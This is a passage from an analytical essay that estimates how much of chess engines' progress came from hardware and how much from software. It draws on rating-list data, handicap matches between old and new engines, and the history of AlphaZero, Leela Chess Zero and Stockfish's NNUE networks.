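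Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study "The relative importance of hardware and software progress: evidence from computer chess" measured how much engines improved at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. This puts software's share at a third, much like Hyatt's result for Crafty. Later in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu group chess with two other fields and describe hardware's contribution as only slightly larger than software's. Fixing the clock speed does not remove all hardware progress, because newer processors also do more work in each cycle. A comparison that ignored this would count some hardware gains as software gains.

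### What a doubling is worth

Most of these estimates depend on a single figure for the value of a doubling, and published figures vary widely. Hyatt recalled that people once assumed 100 points and more recently 50 to 70. According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), the usual estimate had fallen from 50 points to about 30 within ten years, as engines became stronger. In an earlier post, Hyatt refused to use a general estimate because ten doublings multiply any error by ten.

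The table applies four of these values to Hyatt's ten doublings. The third column uses Crafty's own gain of 360 points, and the last column adds the 300 points by which Crafty had fallen behind Rybka.

| Elo per doubling | Gain from hardware | Software's share, Crafty only | Software's share, best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 55% | 69% |
| 50 | 500 | 42% | 57% |
| 80 | 800 | 31% | 45% |
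| 100 | 1,000 | 26% | 40% |

A value of 30 is too low for programs of 1995 to 2010, and Hyatt's own measurements support a value near 80. But using the value of 50 found in the literature would raise software's share for the best program from 45% to 57%, which would imply that software had contributed more than hardware.

SSDF's members retested existing programs when they changed machines in 2008, which provides another measurement. The new machines had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace estimated from CCRL's data that each doubling of the number of cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for doubling the clock speed, less than half of what Hyatt measured two years later. This result is fragile because the estimates being subtracted are uncertain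 and add up to about as much as the total gain.

Miscounting the doublings can cause as large an error. Suppose hardware became 400 times faster and each doubling was worth 70 points. That is about 8.64 doublings, worth 605 points. Anyone who dropped a zero and used a factor of 40 would get only about 373 points and would wrongly credit software with the other 232, more than four years of progress at SSDF's average pace.

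### Points of different sizes

The value of a rating point also depends on which programs play each other. When a program plays a slightly better copy of itself, the better copy finds nearly everything the other finds and a little more, so small improvements win many games. The same improvements win fewer games against a varied field. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by Michael Hippke, reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in tests between versions of Stockfish, but only 379 points stronger on CCRL's list. Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle also used games between versions of one program, so the figure of 200 points per ply is probably too high for games against other opponents.

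CCRL's figure may err in the other direction. CCRL calculates ratings with a program called BayesElo. In a thread started by Schröder (2021), *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, argued that BayesElo shrinks rating differences when many games end in draws. He thought the shrinkage had been about 10% a few years earlier, but that by 2021 the best engines drew so often that it might be removing up to half of the gains from new versions from the ratings. Another contributor found it odd that CCRL's ratings rose in an almost straight line through 2020, when small neural networks made engines much stronger.

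Kaufman preferred Ordo, a program that uses the ordinary Elo formula. It removes one distortion but does not provide a natural scale. Pohl (2026), whose separate list uses Ordo, sets Stockfish 19's rating at 3905 by choice and warns that no realistic human ratings exist for engines this strong. Pohl also starts the games from openings chosen to reduce draws, which should spread the ratings further apart.

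A contributor to Schröder's thread suggested that conventional engines might be improving mainly at tactics, which decide games against similar engines but may matter less in chess generally. Kaufman had tested this by playing engines of very different strengths against Leela Chess Zero, which chooses moves differently. The rating differences between these engines shrank by about a third. Kaufman thought the progress was real but that the lists overstated it.

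These distortions matter less when the quantities being compared come from the same games. Hyatt measured the software gain and the value of a doubling against the same opponents with the same formula, so anything that stretched or shrank the rating scale would have affected both. The distortions could differ if the total gain came from SSDF, the value of a doubling from games between two copies of one program, and the software gain from CCRL.

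### Turning Stockfish's rating into compute

The choice of scale becomes especially important when researchers convert ratings into an efficiency factor. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, track Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 by how much less compute it needs for the same performance. They convert a rating gap with the formula

efficiency factor = exp(Elo gap / 142.987)

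A gap of about 99 points gives a factor of 2, because 142.987 × ln 2 is 99.1, and a gap of 329 points gives a factor of 10. The resulting series rises gradually, apart from a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

Because the formula is exponential, moderate differences in ratings become large differences in compute. The gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, which converts to an efficiency factor of about 83, but 379 points on CCRL, which converts to only 14. Hippke measured the factor directly as 32, or five doublings. Matching that measurement requires a rate of 126 points per doubling for Stockfish's own tests and 76 for CCRL. The formula's 99 points per doubling fits neither set of ratings well, though it would be a reasonable compromise if the kind of rating were unknown.

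No single rate can be right at every level of play either. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that software progress is hard to reduce to one multiplier, because a new method may save more compute in large searches than in small ones. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved in less than a month. An old program may need a modest amount of extra compute to reach an easy target but an enormous amount to reach a hard one.

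The more credible estimates attribute between a third and a half of the best programs' progress to software. The Deep Blue match offers a rough check. Deep Blue was about 1,000 times faster than a PC in 1997, or ten doublings, and Hyatt's figures imply that home computers took about 15 years to gain that much speed. If software supplied a third of all progress, PCs would have needed 10 years to play as well as Deep Blue, and if it supplied half, seven and a half years. They took eight or nine, which corresponds to a software share of 40% to 47%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that Deep Blue and the PC programs of 1997 made equally good use of each position they searched.

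## New engines on old computers, and old engines on new ones

Estimates based on rating lists depend on how many rating points a doubling of speed adds, and nobody knows that figure well. A handicap match avoids this problem. The tester slows down the newer of two engines until they score equally, and the size of the slowdown is the efficiency factor, whatever scale the ratings use.

### Two matches, two answers

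The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a pair of such matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. In the first match, the old engine plays on a computer of its own time, and the tester measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on a modern computer, and the tester measures how much compute the old engine needs to win. In Christiano's invented example, the new engine might win the first match with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to win the second.

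On a graph of playing strength against compute, where each step along the compute axis is a doubling, each engine has its own curve, and the efficiency factor is the horizontal distance between the two curves. If a better algorithm saved the same proportion of work at every level, that distance would be the same everywhere and both matches would give the same factor. But the old engine's curve usually flattens sooner. A programmer in 1995 chose methods that worked well at a few thousand positions per second and had no reason to care whether they would still work well at ten million.

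Christiano therefore counts three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The first match mostly measures better software, on the task the old engine was built for. The second match measures better software and adaptation together. Most published rates of software progress fall between the two results, depending on the hardware the testers used.

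Developers still adapt engines to faster computers. Stockfish's developers try out most changes in very fast games, because they need tens of thousands of games to detect a small improvement. But some changes help only when the engine has a lot of time. *Dev Builds » 20250817-2046* (Next Chess Move, 2025) describes a change that the developers accepted after about 86,000 games at a very long time limit. A change like that can make the engine stronger on a fast computer but not on a slow one.

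The first match is also biased, because hardly anyone tunes a modern engine for a slow computer. Christiano suggested using whichever modern engine runs best on tiny machines, and noted that the result would still understate what programmers could do if they tried. He also proposed matching the old machine's memory and removing opening books and endgame tables where possible. Large computers produced some of that knowledge by playing huge numbers of games or working through endgames exhaustively, and counting this development compute as human ingenuity would overstate what programmers achieved.

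### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

Hippke had already run something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) is about situations in which existing computers could deliver a capability if better algorithms were known. In chess, the question is how old a PC could be and still play at Kasparov's level with later software.

Hippke used Stockfish 8, released in 2016 before Stockfish had a neural network, and limited the number of positions it could search. It played about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older engines, which tied the results to known ratings. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each search speed to a processor and a year.

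At full speed the engine's rating was about 3400. It fell to Kasparov's 2850 when the engine was slowed to the equivalent of 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs about 70 million. So with 2016 software, an ordinary desktop could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

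The overhang was smaller at lower levels of play. Hippke later agreed that Stockfish 8 reduced the computing power needed by a factor of roughly 30 compared with engines from about 2000. On the 386 processors of the late 1980s, the advantage was even smaller, because a very slow machine cannot do much with any algorithm. Neural engines perform even worse on old processors. Hippke allowed for errors of up to two years in the dates and kept the memory constant, which is unrealistic for the oldest machines.

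*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the work using speeds that people had measured for Stockfish on old PCs, from 1,000 positions per second on a 386 from 1989 to 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. This moved the estimated date at which a PC could have reached Kasparov's level to about 1997. The PC engines of the time reached it in about 2006, so the overhang was about nine years.

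That is about how long desktop computers took to catch up with Deep Blue. If Hippke is right, ordinary PCs were already fast enough when Kasparov lost, and only the software was missing.

### What halving the speed costs

The 2021 experiment also produced a table of how an engine's strength falls as it gets slower. It started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 on one core of a 2.4 GHz processor. The engine searched about 17.5 million positions per move at CCRL's pace of 22.5 seconds. Hippke played it against a copy with half the thinking time, and repeated the halving twelve times.

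| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost by the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Single rows are noisy because Hippke played only 100 games for some of them, and a result from 100 games can easily be off by 20 points or more. Grouping the halvings in fours removes most of the noise. The engine lost 97 points over the first four halvings, or about 24 per halving, then about 100 per halving over the next four and about 225 per halving over the last four. The figures from the 2020 experiment are smoother and show the same pattern, with the loss per halving rising steadily from about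 30 points to 309.

The popular rule of 70 points per doubling therefore holds only in the middle of the range. This is probably because each doubling of speed adds roughly the same search depth, and an extra ply helps an engine searching ten plies deep more than one searching thirty. The curve also depends on the engine. The gain fell below 70 points per doubling above about 1 million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only above 4 million for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013.

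The differences in the table are probably exaggerated, because every step comes from games between copies of one program, but larger tests by Stockfish's developers also show the decline. According to *Useful data*, a page of the project's wiki, eight times as much thinking time was worth about 393 points (131 per doubling) when the slower side had ten seconds per game, and 218 points (73 per doubling) when the slower side had one minute.

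Newer versions also gain less from extra time than older ones at the same time limit, because they are already further into diminishing returns. In five-second games, 20% more time added 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15.

The table also casts doubt on the 1997 date. By interpolation between its rows, Stockfish 8 needed to search about 83,000 positions per move to play at 2850. At a tournament pace of three minutes per move, that is 460 positions per second, less than half the speed of the 386 from 1989. The 1997 date fits a PC with about one second per move. But the SSDF ratings that Hippke used for the engines of the time come from games at tournament pace, so a fair comparison would give Stockfish three minutes as well.

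Even if the rating scale were wrong by 200 points, the engine would need only about 1,900 positions per second, which PCs reached in the early 1990s. The true overhang was probably well over nine years, but it is hard to say how much longer, because the oldest machines had little memory and Hippke had to recompile Stockfish for their simpler processors to get it to run.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

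Christiano's second match is much harder to run, as Hippke found in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Christiano suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship, but early versions of Fritz cannot communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead tried Rebel 6, from a series that had been among the strongest since the 1980s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14, with both engines given the same thinking time.

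A result like that shows only that the gap is enormous. Based on the published ratings, Hippke expected about one draw in 2,200 games, so getting even ten draws would have taken one processor core about 15 days. Giving Rebel enough extra time to level the match would have taken far longer.

Hippke settled for comparing engines eight years apart, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Over the same period, the speed of the best processor for less than about $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. That is about an eightfold improvement, or three doublings, compared with five doublings from software.

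Hippke also measured how much Stockfish 3 gained from those three doublings, and found it was 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on CCRL's list and 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms explained the rest.

This probably gives software too little credit. Both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they contain only software gains, and the gain from faster computers comes on top. Someone who replaced Stockfish 3 on a 2013 PC with Stockfish 13 on a 2021 PC would have gained 189 points from the computer and another 379 from the program. On those figures software's share is 67%, or 77% if the gap is 631 points. Counting in doublings, which avoids ratings altogether, gives five out of eight, or 63%. (Before running the test, Hippke had guessed 70%, but on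 the assumption that computers had become 400 times faster in eight years.)

The factor of 32 lies between the 14 and 83 that the formula of Erdil and colleagues gives for the two gaps. The formula's constant matches a rule in *Useful data* that each 1% of extra speed adds 1.43 points in one-minute games. That rule is meant for speedups of up to about 5%, so factors of 14 and 83 are far outside its intended range. In ten-second games, each 1% adds 2.10 points, and a formula based on that figure would convert 631 points into a factor of 20 rather than 83.

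All of Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold in longer games, but the developers' tests of later versions suggest that the factor grows with game length. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to draw level in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The second figure must be an extrapolation, because the published results stop at eight times, where Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind. But even those results rule out a factor as low as six for one-minute games. Stockfish's developers announced a factor of at least six, which matches the figure for ten-second games.

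Search depth is not a safe substitute for such matches. Stockfish 10 searches 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 plies, but much of that difference comes from Stockfish 17 pruning more branches. In the *Hardware vs Software* thread, one participant argued that reducing the effective branching factor from 4 to 2 had made a 20-ply search a million times faster. Another replied that programs that prune more play worse at the same depth. The million is the correct ratio of positions searched, but it doesn't measure how much less computation a program needs to play equally well.

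### A phone against a desktop

*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes the best-known handicap match. Silver, an editor at ChessBase, had heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, say that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers had. To test this, Silver ran a new engine on a phone against an old one on a fast desktop.

The new engine, Komodo 8, was then at the top of CCRL's single-processor list and ran on an LG phone from 2013. The old engine, Deep Shredder 10 from 2006, ran on a desktop with a four-core Intel i7 processor. Silver timed Komodo on both machines, and the phone took about 50 times longer to search 20 plies. Each side had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo won four games and drew two, and its 5–1 score corresponds to a rating lead of 280 points.

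Taken at face value, this means an efficiency factor of more than 50 in eight years, because the phone would have needed an even bigger handicap to make the match level. Readers raised several objections:

- Six games is a very small sample. Silver had to enter every move by hand and stopped when the result looked clear. If the engines had been equally strong, all four decisive games would still have gone Komodo's way one time in sixteen.
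- Silver chose the opening moves, and some readers thought that they hurt Shredder. However, each engine played both sides of all three openings, so a bad opening would have hurt both.
- Software from 2006 may not make full use of a processor designed years later. The factor of 50 is Komodo's speed ratio, and Shredder may have gained less from the desktop.
- One reader said that phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than desktops in general benchmarks. Another had timed a chess engine on a different phone and desktop and found a ratio of 41, which supports Silver's figure.

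The third objection seems the most serious, because it could bring the true handicap well below 50. ChessBase also sold Komodo, and the article ends by recommending it. But a reader reported a similar result with a different pair of programs, in which Stockfish 5 on an iPhone beat Deep Fritz 10.1 on a 16-core workstation in almost every game.

A later test avoids most of these problems. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), a thread on a computer chess forum, Roman Zhukov reported a match between Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020, just before it adopted a neural network. Both ran on the same processor, but Fruit had about 1,000 times as much time per move. Fruit searched 275 million positions per move, close to what a PC could search at tournament pace when Fruit was new, while Stockfish searched 187,000. Stockfish won 52 games, drew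 37 and lost 11, a lead of about 150 rating points.

So fifteen years of software were worth a factor of more than 1,000 against an engine running in roughly its normal conditions. Fruit was rated somewhat above 2800, and adding 150 points puts Stockfish at at least 2950. This also agrees with Hippke's table, in which Stockfish 8 plays at about 3000 with that many positions per move.

Later tests have also shown large factors. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, goni-K26 matched Houdini 6, one of the strongest engines from before neural evaluation, against 20 current engines in May 2026, giving Houdini 100 times as much time as its opponents. Houdini scored almost exactly 50% over 600 games. Against Stockfish 17 it scored a third of the points, though from only 30 games.

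Engines from the same period can also differ greatly in strength. In SSDF results quoted in *Hardware vs Software*, Rybka 3, running on one 1.2 GHz core, scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, both running on four 2.4 GHz cores. Its opponents had up to eight times the computing power, though any work their cores duplicated would have reduced that advantage. A buyer in 2008 could therefore get about the same playing strength from the best program as from a second-rank program on a much more expensive computer.

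### Whether the software needed the hardware

These matches measure how well new software runs on little compute. Some chess programmers object that the software could not have existed without the faster machines. In *The future of computer chess*, mclane (2025) proposed a strict test in which a modern program must beat the Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer from 1993, on the same 5 MHz processor with 64 KB for the program and 8 KB of working memory. mclane argued that if a new idea does not fit into that space, it may be hardware progress rather than software progress.

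Another participant in the thread thought that most software improvements had been impossible until computers had more memory and speed. Someone replied that by the same logic there had been no software progress since 1948, because programmers in the 1980s also had better machines than Alan Turing. Stockfish without its neural network would run well on a PC from 2005, so the better program was possible on that hardware.

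The developers' measurements suggest that memory matters less than the objection implies. In one-minute games, cutting Stockfish's table of stored positions from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered its rating by 48 points. In four-minute games, cutting the table from 256 MB to 1 MB lowered the rating by 95 points. Both losses are small beside the hundreds of points that separate the engines. In Zhukov's test, Stockfish had 8 MB for its table and Fruit had 256 MB. The results could be quite different on a machine with 8 KB of memory.

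Hippke's and Zhukov's results show that, on computers from about 1990 onwards, new software gives a gain equal to a decade or more of hardware progress. This contradicts a participant in the older thread, who bet that a programmer who travelled back in time with all of today's knowledge could gain no more than a couple of years. Regan credits late move reductions with much of the gain from software, but the same participant suspected that such methods need a fairly deep search before they help, so they might not help at all on a slow machine.

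The objection is stronger when it concerns discovery. The participant who defended software progress most firmly also said that hardware had enabled it, through the internet and by letting programmers test each change in many fast games. A programmer in 1997 could have run something like Stockfish 8 but could hardly have developed it, because that took more games than the computers of the time could play. Hardware progress therefore shortened the delay both by making home computers faster and by letting developers run more tests.

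### Which split answers the question

Christiano later compared Fritz, the 1995 world champion program, with Hippke's results for Stockfish 8. Modern software would have let someone win that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software therefore contributed 5.6 doublings and hardware at least 10, which puts software's share at no more than 36% of the total doublings. Christiano judged software several times less important than hardware.

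Software looks far more important if the target is the strength of engines in 2015, because adding compute to an engine from the 1990s barely brings it closer to that level. On the flat part of the older engine's curve, each doubling of compute adds a few points at most, so closing a gap of several hundred points could take more doublings than any computer will ever provide. Zhukov's match shows the beginning of this flattening, since Fruit lost even with 1,000 times as much time.

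The measured factors differ in the way Christiano's argument predicts:

| Older engine | Newer engine | Conditions | Efficiency factor | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) | Stockfish 8 (2016) | 1995 championship level | About 50 | 3.7 years |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (2020) | Tournament pace for Fruit | Over 1,000 | Under 1.5 years |
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | 15-minute games | Over 50 | Under 1.4 years |
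| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | Games of 30 seconds or less | 32 | 1.6 years |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | Ten-second games | 6 | 1.2 years |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | One-minute games | 16 | 0.8 years |

Software progress looks slowest in the first row, where the level of play is lowest. The rows differ in more than level of play, since the later pairs also come from years when volunteers were donating huge amounts of computer time for testing. But the last two rows involve the same engines and differ only in thinking time.

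The split between hardware and software therefore depends on the level of play at which it is measured, and the right level depends on the question. Explaining why today's best engines are so much better than those of 1995 requires the split at today's level, where software accounts for most of the improvement.

The delay is the time ordinary computers take to reach an older, lower level of play, the one the frontier machine had at the start. The right comparison is therefore Christiano's first match, with the frontier machine as the old system. For an ordinary PC program of 1995, that comparison attributes about a third of the improvement, or less, to software. Software's share should be higher for Deep Blue, as Christiano also noted, because Deep Blue relied on exceptional compute and was much further along its own curve of strength against compute. At 200 million positions per second and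 three minutes per move, it searched about 36 billion positions per move. Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 to play at the same rating, over 400,000 times fewer.

However, only software that existed at the time could shorten the actual delay. PC programs of 2004 to 2006 searched perhaps a million positions per second, about 1/200 as many as Deep Blue, and already played at about its level. Later programs needed even less computation to reach that level. They came too late to affect when desktops caught up, but they are why a cheap phone could later do the same.

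## Neural engines: trained on large computers, played on small ones

Deep Blue needed its exceptional hardware every time it played. Since 2017, the heaviest computation behind the strongest engines has increasingly gone into training a neural network beforehand, which a much smaller machine can then run. A neural network is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes until the output is useful. Copying finished weights costs almost nothing, so the delay in reaching ordinary computers depends partly on who trains a good network and whether they share it.

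### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.

AlphaZero uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search follows one line of play at a time, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that have not yet been tried often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of the positions reached through each move, then plays the move it has explored most. Averaging lets the network's errors partly cancel out, whereas in an alpha-beta search a single badly misjudged position can decide the move.

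AlphaZero learned by playing itself. The training program adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had preferred. The improved network then guided the search in later games. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours.

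AlphaZero needed one machine with four TPUs to play. It searched 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. In 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28 and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. In a 1,000-game match with three hours per side for each game plus 15 seconds per move, it won 155 games and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018), a lead of about 52 points.

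Playing the training games took 45,000 TPU-hours, so the four-TPU machine would have needed about 15 months to play them all. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one of its first-generation TPUs to that of a Titan V, a graphics card they call commodity hardware, so a wealthy hobbyist could have assembled a similar machine in 2018. But the hobbyist would have had no network to run on it, because DeepMind published its method and some of the games but not the weights.

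### How volunteers rebuilt it

Chess programmers immediately began to argue about how hard AlphaZero would be to copy. Milos and Rémi Coulom reached very different answers in *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*. Coulom, who wrote the rating program BayesElo, thought about 100 volunteers could do it in a few months. He assumed a TPU was five to ten times as fast as a GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card of the time. AlphaZero's games would then have taken 225,000 to 450,000 hours on one card, or three to six months on 100 cards running day and night.

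Milos pointed to Leela Zero, a volunteer project that was copying DeepMind's Go program. Its 1,000 volunteers took a month to play as many games as DeepMind had played in three hours. Milos therefore expected 100 volunteers to need at least a year to reach the level of Stockfish 8.

Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's authors, announced Leela Chess Zero, a chess version of Leela Zero, in January 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the project adapted that program's code and followed DeepMind's method, but spread the work across volunteers' computers. Each volunteer runs a small program that downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and sends them to a central server. The project uses these games to train the next network. By June 2025, volunteers had contributed over 2.5 billion games, more than 50 times as many as AlphaZero played in training.

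In April 2018, Silver (the ChessBase editor who ran the Komodo match, not DeepMind's David Silver) rated the new engine Leela at 2700 on good hardware (*Leela Chess Zero*, 2018). That spring Leela entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and finished last, with two draws and one win from 28 games, and the win came when its opponent crashed. But in February 2019 it lost the championship final to the latest Stockfish by 50.5–49.5, and in May it won the next final 53.5–46.5.

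Leela took about 13 months from its announcement to match the best engine, so Milos's forecast was closer. But that engine was a newer version of Stockfish than the one AlphaZero played. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports that a user's tests in December 2018 had already put one of Leela's networks above Stockfish 9 on four cores.

Leela's developers spent some of the time rediscovering details that DeepMind's first paper had left out. One was a setting that controls how readily the search tries unfamiliar moves. They had tried values that were too low and too high before DeepMind published the value it had used, in its second paper in December 2018. The paper also reported that AlphaZero chose moves partly at random only for the first 15 moves of each training game. Leela had continued to do so all game, and its developers blamed this for its poor endgames.

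By then Leela's best network was almost six months old, and volunteers had begun to leave. They started to return when a better network arrived. For a project that runs on donated computing power, a missing detail can therefore mean losing computing power as well as time.

Leela also needed graphics cards. When it beat Stockfish in another TCEC final in early 2020, it ran on four RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards, while Stockfish ran 176 threads on 88 processor cores. Few ordinary buyers own four such cards, so the 14 months between AlphaZero's paper and the first close final measure how long frontier capability took to reach expensive home hardware.

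### A network for an ordinary processor

NNUE, a small neural network for scoring chess positions, removed the need for a graphics card. (The letters stand for "efficiently updatable neural network", in reverse order.) Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the method came from engines for shogi, or Japanese chess. It replaces the hand-written evaluation function and keeps the alpha-beta search. In simplified form, it works like this:

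1. Each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a white knight is on f3. Only about 30 inputs are "yes" in any position, because there are at most 32 pieces.
2. The first layer holds a set of running totals, say 256 of them. Every input has one weight for each total, and the engine adds up the weights of all the "yes" inputs. With 30 pieces, this takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.
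3. When the knight moves from f3 to e5, two inputs change. The engine subtracts the weights for the old square and adds those for the new one, which takes 512 operations instead of 7,680. A capture changes three inputs.
4. A few much smaller layers turn the totals into a single score, which the search uses just as it used the old one.

This suits an alpha-beta search because each position it visits is one move away from the last, so the engine rarely has to calculate the totals from scratch.

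The network still slows Stockfish down. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish searches over 50 million positions per second with NNUE, about half its speed without it. The better evaluation more than made up for this. When the developers added NNUE on 6 August 2020, it gained 93 Elo points over the old evaluation in 60,000 games on single cores, and 89 points in 40,000 slower games on eight threads. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the gain over the previous release was 130 points.

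At first Stockfish used the network only when material was fairly balanced and kept the faster classical evaluation for other positions. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this combination added about 20 more points. But the networks kept improving. By August 2023 the classical evaluation was about 250 points weaker, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, and the developers removed it.

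### The delay from AlphaZero to a home computer

AlphaZero was 52 points stronger than Stockfish 8 in the longer match, but Stockfish was running on 44 cores. A home computer with four cores has one-eleventh of that power, or about 3.5 doublings less. At 30 points per doubling, a reasonable value for strong engines, Stockfish would be about 100 points weaker on the home computer. To match AlphaZero, a home computer therefore needed an engine about 150 points better than Stockfish 8.

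Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was about that much stronger, according to Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*. Stockfish with NNUE added another 130 points a few months later. Rating gaps between engines tend to be wider in fast games, so some of these gains might disappear at AlphaZero's time limit. If a third of the gains disappeared, Stockfish 11 would fall short, but the NNUE version would still be nearly 190 points stronger than Stockfish 8.

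So the desktop delay was between 25 and 32 months, and the longer figure is safer. Deep Blue's was eight to nine years. The difference is not surprising, since Deep Blue was about 1,000 times faster than a PC of its day, while AlphaZero's playing machine was roughly equal to four graphics cards. Stockfish was also improving quickly, by about 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021 according to the Stockfish 14 announcement. At that rate, a gain of 150 points takes a little under two years.

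Most of this catching up did not require repeating AlphaZero's training. Stockfish 11 had no neural network, and the first NNUE networks were trained on Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions. If DeepMind had kept its method secret, home computers might have reached AlphaZero's level at nearly the same time, although Leela's success probably made Stockfish's developers more interested in neural networks.

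### One engine's output trains another

Stockfish began to depend on large-scale neural training in 2021. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on Leela's openly licensed data. A month later, Stockfish 14 used a network trained on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. A new training program could produce a good network on graphics cards in a couple of hours.

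This is a way of moving knowledge from a large network to a small one. Leela's network is too slow for a deep search on an ordinary processor, but it judges individual positions well. The small network learns to imitate those judgements at a fraction of the cost. (AI developers do something similar with language models, and call it distillation.)

The couple of hours doesn't include the computing needed to produce the data. The announcement of Stockfish 18 mentions over 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. AlphaZero used 800 steps of search for each move of its training games. If each Leela evaluation took as much search, AlphaZero's four-TPU machine would need about 32 years to produce them all. Volunteers have already done that work for Leela, and anyone who trains a new network can use the results for free.

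The developers build the trained network into the program, so a user downloads one file and runs it on a processor.

### Fishtest and the cost of finding improvements

Development compute also goes into testing. Fishtest, which Linscott created for the Stockfish project, distributes games to volunteers' computers. When a programmer proposes a change, those computers play the changed version against the current one, usually in very fast games at first. If the change passes, they repeat the test with slower games. Volunteers can submit new networks for testing in the same way.

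Fishtest plays games until the results sufficiently favor one of two hypotheses, for instance that the change is worth −0.5 points or that it is worth +1.5. As results arrive, it updates the logarithm of the ratio between the hypotheses' likelihoods. It accepts the change if this figure reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. At either threshold, the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other (e^2.94 ≈ 19), which keeps the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a change near 5%.

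Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200814-1439* (2020) records a small improvement from bringing the scales of the neural and classical evaluations closer together. The change passed testing after 9,840 fast games and 44,424 slower ones. It won 2,492 of the slower games, lost 2,294 and drew the rest, a gain of about 1.5 Elo points. At a minute per side, the slower games would take one processor core two months.

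The two tests of NNUE itself were larger. If a typical game lasted 60 moves and both sides used all their time, the 60,000 single-core games took about 22 days of one core's time, and the 40,000 games on eight threads took the equivalent of about 240 days.

Gains counted as algorithmic therefore partly reflect the computing power used in development. Erdil and colleagues note that a study that relates software progress only to the number of programmers may miss growth in the computing power used for experiments. The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 has this problem, because it covers eight years of Fishtest and the introduction of NNUE.

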